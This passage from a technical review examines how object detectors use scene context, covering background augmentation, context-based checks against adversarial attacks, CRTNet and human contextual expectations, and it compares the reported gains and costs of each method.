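Zlotnikov and colleagues used far fewer altered images and found no such loss. They retrained YOLO26M on about 118,000 COCO photographs plus about 11,000 altered ones, roughly 9% extra. Each retrained version used one kind of alteration, such as new backgrounds or rotated objects. On 990 ordinary photographs, average precision rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points for the five main versions, and reported misses fell by 8.9% to 21.1%.

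The fall in misses may not be separate evidence from the rise in average precision. In every row of the results, average precision and misses per photograph add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers calculated misses from average precision instead of counting them. If so, the baseline of 0.123 misses per photograph would be an unreliable starting point for estimating how many objects YOLO26M loses on new backgrounds. The retrained versions also produced 22% to 36% more boxes, and the results don't show how many of the extra boxes were false reports.

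The gains were also small where they mattered most. On new natural backgrounds, the ordinary version kept 34.6% of its average precision and the version trained on such backgrounds kept 38.5%. (YOLO26M kept 93% in the paper's main test, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

Training on new backgrounds raised the average score on four other kinds of change from 0.872 to 0.880, a gain of less than one point. The paper reports a gain of 11.3 points, but its average for the ordinary model includes new backgrounds, by far that model's worst result, while its average for the retrained model leaves them out. Backgrounds of random cloudy noise gave the best result on ordinary photographs, so the benefit may have little to do with learning that objects can appear in unusual places. The experiment did not include any attacks.

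Gairola and colleagues chose objects to paste according to what was already in the photograph, which ordinary pasting ignores. Their method finds the class of the largest object and favours new objects that rarely appear with it, such as a giraffe with a kitchen appliance. This narrowed the performance gap between typical and atypical neighbours by up to 1.6 points on COCO photographs and up to 23 points on artificial scenes, without lowering overall performance. On real photographs, most of a gap of 5 to 11 points remained. They also found that several common training methods narrowed the gap partly by making the detector worse with typical neighbours.

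Image generators can supply scenes that are hard to photograph. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, point out that erasing a skier may leave the skis floating in mid-air, so they trained a generator to redraw the whole scene in the style of the original photograph. On a dataset of 60 object classes in six contexts, a classifier's accuracy for its worst combination of object and context rose from 35.0% to 49.2%, and its overall accuracy rose from 85.3% to 85.8%. With the same number of images from a standard generator, worst-case accuracy was 33.5%, so extra data alone did not produce the gain. Six methods that did not add generated images raised worst-case accuracy to between 37.8% and 43.3%, but all of them slightly lowered overall accuracy.

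These results are for classifiers, which could avoid the background entirely if they were given a cut-out of the object. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) rejects this option because it needs reliable cut-outs every time the model runs, and instead swaps the backgrounds during training. Cutting out the object first would be circular for a detector, because its task is to find the object.

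### Using context as a check

A system can also leave the detector unchanged and check whether its detections make sense together. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built such a check for Faster R-CNN. In their example, stickers on a stop sign make the detector classify it as a speed limit sign, but the zebra crossing and street-name plate nearby still suggest a stop sign.

One system links every region that the detector proposes to every other region and to the whole scene. For each region, it records the visual features and how strongly information from elsewhere changed them. A small network for each class learns from normal photographs to compress and rebuild these records. When the detector reports a speed limit sign, for example, the network for that class rebuilds the region's record, and a large error suggests that the label is wrong. A network for "background"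 does the same for regions where the detector reports nothing.

Li and colleagues measured performance as the probability that an attacked region gets a larger error than a clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. On COCO, this was 0.96 for mislabelled objects, 0.98 for hidden ones and 0.89 for invented ones. Without the explicit records of how regions affected one another, the figures were 0.90, 0.98 and 0.81. These records therefore hardly helped with hidden objects, although the visual features also contain some information from the surroundings.

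A useful check must also raise few false alarms. When its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of clean regions, the system caught 54% of 1,000 altered stop signs. It caught 74% at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 93% at 10%. If one region in 1,000 were under attack, then among 100,000 regions the 1% setting would catch 74 of the 100 attacks but also flag 999 clean regions, so only 7% of the alarms would be real. At the 0.1% setting, about 35% would be real, but the system would miss 46 attacks.

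Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, designed a simpler check that works with any detector. They turn the detector's output into a kind of sentence, in which each word is an object's class and its rough position on a 3 × 3 grid. They train a language model on the correct labels of ordinary photographs to learn which words go together. To check a new image, the system hides each word in turn, and the model estimates how likely that word is given the others. The least likely word determines the image's score.

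If a detector reports a table, a fork and a horse, for example, the horse will probably get a low score. If an attack hides the fork, the table that remains is still plausible. The results follow this pattern. On the same measure, applied to whole images, the check scored 0.84 to 0.90 for mislabelled or invented objects, but for hidden objects it scored 0.74 on PASCAL VOC and only 0.55 on COCO, where photographs contain more objects. The test left out photographs with a single object because there would be nothing to compare it with. A surroundings-only attack usually aims to hide an object, which is what this check detects least well.

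Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't catch a bus mislabelled as a car, because both belong on a road, but they argue that such an error is less dangerous. Later attacks passed context checks by using false labels that fitted the rest of the scene.

Neither study tested an attack that changes only the surroundings. Li and colleagues kept their changes within the target object's box, so the surroundings remained trustworthy evidence. Yin and colleagues made slight changes across the whole image. An attacker who controls the background can alter the evidence the check depends on.

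These checks can also raise false alarms on genuine but unusual scenes, because a real fire hydrant in a kitchen breaks the same learned rules as a false label. The clean regions in the stop-sign test came from ordinary photographs, so the false alarm rate could be much higher for unusual scenes. If the system discards the hydrant, the check causes a miss. It would be safer to keep the detection and ask a person to look. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) offers a large set of COCO photographs with generated objects, some suited to the scene and some not, which researchers could use to measure these false alarms.

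*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing two models instead of comparing an object with its scene. One model draws boxes around objects and the other outlines them, and the score is the share of all their detections on which they agree. If both find the same four objects, the score is 1. If an attack makes the first model miss three of them, the score falls to 0.25. An elephant in a living room isn't flagged as long as both models find it. But the models also agree when both miss an object, so the check would not reveal a background that fools them in the same way.

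Defences that look for a patch and mask it face a different problem when an attack changes only the surroundings. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) notes that defences with a mathematical guarantee assume a limited number and size of patches, and a pattern that fills the whole background breaks that assumption. A defence could instead mask everything except the object. This might work well, since the detectors that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested missed only 13% more objects against a solid-colour background, but the defence would first have to locate the object.

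### Keeping object and scene evidence apart

Bomatter and colleagues designed CRTNet so that it can fall back on the object when the scene is misleading. One part of the network sees only a crop of the object, and another sees the whole image. CRTNet makes one prediction from the crop and another from the crop and scene together. It also estimates how far to trust the first prediction, using only the crop, and calls this confidence p:

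final answer = p × object-only prediction + (1 − p) × prediction with context

Suppose a mug is in a bathroom. The crop alone gives "mug" a probability of 0.7, but adding the scene lowers it to 0.2. If p, the weight on the crop-only prediction, is 0.9, the final probability is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. If the mug is blurred and p is 0.3, the final probability is 0.35.

CRTNet loses more accuracy than people do when an unsuitable background replaces a suitable one, but it compares more favourably with DenseNet, a classifier that sees only the crop. The table shows accuracy in the original photographs and on incongruent backgrounds.

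| Width of object (degrees) | DenseNet, original | CRTNet, original | DenseNet, incongruent | CRTNet, incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 13.1% | 50.2% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| 1.75–2.25 | 45.4% | 78.4% | 39.7% | 41.2% |
| 3.5–4.5 | 67.1% | 91.5% | 55.4% | 51.1% |
| 7–9 | 74.9% | 92.9% | 63.5% | 66.4% |

CRTNet gains 18 to 37 points in the original photographs and does about as well as DenseNet on incongruent backgrounds. A large drop in accuracy between suitable and unsuitable scenes can therefore mean that a model gets a lot of help from suitable scenes, not that it does unusually badly in unsuitable ones. But CRTNet is still 7 to 26 points less accurate on incongruent backgrounds than when it sees almost no background, so it gives the misleading scene too much weight.

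The design also limits what a surroundings-only attack could do. Pixels outside the crop can't change p or the object-only prediction. When p is 0.9, they can change the final probability of any class by at most 0.1. Small and blurred objects would have less protection, because p is likely to be lower for them. Nobody has shown that this protection would carry over to a working detector. CRTNet is given the correct box, but an attack on a detector could stop it from producing a box at all.

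Katti, Peelen and Arun (2019), in *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, also kept the two kinds of evidence apart, but took the context from people. Eleven participants looked at 650 scenes without cars or people and judged how likely cars and people were to appear in each scene, where they would be and how large. Their answers agreed closely. The researchers then trained a model to predict these expectations from a heavily blurred scene, so that they could use them on new photographs without collecting more human judgments.

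Adding the predicted expectations to a network's confidence score made it more accurate at detecting whether a photograph contained a car or a person. In types of scene similar to those the participants saw, Faster R-CNN's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.2% for cars and from 80.6% to 82.0% for people. Across all scenes, the gain for cars and people was about one point. In the similar scenes, accuracy also rose by up to 20 points for some other objects, such as dogs and bicycles, but did not rise for others, and some of these tests used only a few dozen scenes.

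Katti and colleagues conclude that people and networks learn different things about context. People often see roads with no cars on them, so they can learn what a road suggests separately from what a car looks like. Networks are mostly trained on images that show objects and their surroundings together. Other networks learned context from photographs with the objects covered, but adding that context raised accuracy by only about 0.25 points, which supports this conclusion.

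The human expectations improved accuracy by making the system accept weak evidence for a car in a likely place and reject stronger evidence in an unlikely one. This helps in ordinary photographs, but could make the system miss a real car in an unlikely place. The experiments did not test that case.

### The price of ignoring context

*Exploring Person Context and Local Scene Context for Object Detection* (Gupta, Hariharan and Malik, 2015) illustrates what a detector would lose without context. In one of its photographs, a baseball bat is almost indistinguishable from the background, but the batter's pose shows where it must be. Using people as context raised average precision by more than six points for both baseball bats and gloves. The paper's models achieved relative improvements over ordinary detectors of up to 5% overall and 10% for small objects, so an average over all objects understates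 how much context helps with the hardest ones.

The same problem affects how much accuracy a defence loses. Training on pasted objects lowered the average precision of Saha and colleagues' detector by 20 points for chairs, 18 for potted plants and 15 for bottles, which are often small or partly hidden. Average precision fell by only one point for dining tables and two for buses, and rose slightly for aeroplanes. The penalty at the 16th layer lowered it by less than one point across all classes on average, but by five points for potted plants and three for bottles. Some classes had fewer than 100 test images, so the individual figures are imprecise, but they suggest that accuracy falls most for objects that provide the least visual evidence of their own.

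Narrowing the receptive fields had nearly the opposite effect. Average precision fell by 34 points for sofas and 33 for trains, but by only six for bottles. Large objects were affected more because the detector could no longer take in enough of them at once. Most of the drop therefore came from missing parts of the object rather than its context. Woo and Lee recommend that detectors rely less on fragile background cues and more on a vehicle's shape, but this result shows that crudely limiting the background can also make the shape harder to recognise.

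### Tests against both scenes and attacks

None of these studies tests a defence against both natural changes of scene and surroundings-only attacks.

| Method | Cost on ordinary images | Unusual scenes | Surroundings-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on outside influence | Less than 1 point | Untested | Loss falls from 21 to 11 points |
| Training on pasted objects (Saha and colleagues) | 11 points | Untested | Loss falls from 21 to 5 points |
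| Adding 9% altered images | None; a gain of 1.1 to 2.6 points | Small gain on new backgrounds | Untested |
| Pasting unusual neighbours | None overall | Gap narrows by up to 1.6 points on real photographs | Untested |
| Context checks | False alarms | Untested | Untested |
| CRTNet | None; large gains over a crop-only classifier | About as accurate as a crop-only classifier | Untested |
| Human expectations | None; a gain of about 1 to 4 points | Untested | Untested |

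A method that protects a detector against computed patterns may not protect it against unusual backgrounds, or the reverse. The penalty reduces the detector's response to small changes outside the box, which attackers use to search for a pattern, but replacing a whole background is a large change. Similarly, a detector that has seen sofas in jungles may still respond to a computed pattern that resembles no scene. Training on pasted objects is the best evidence that one method could help with both, since it weakened the patch even though the detector had never seen one in training. It also caused one of the largest drops in performance on ordinary images.
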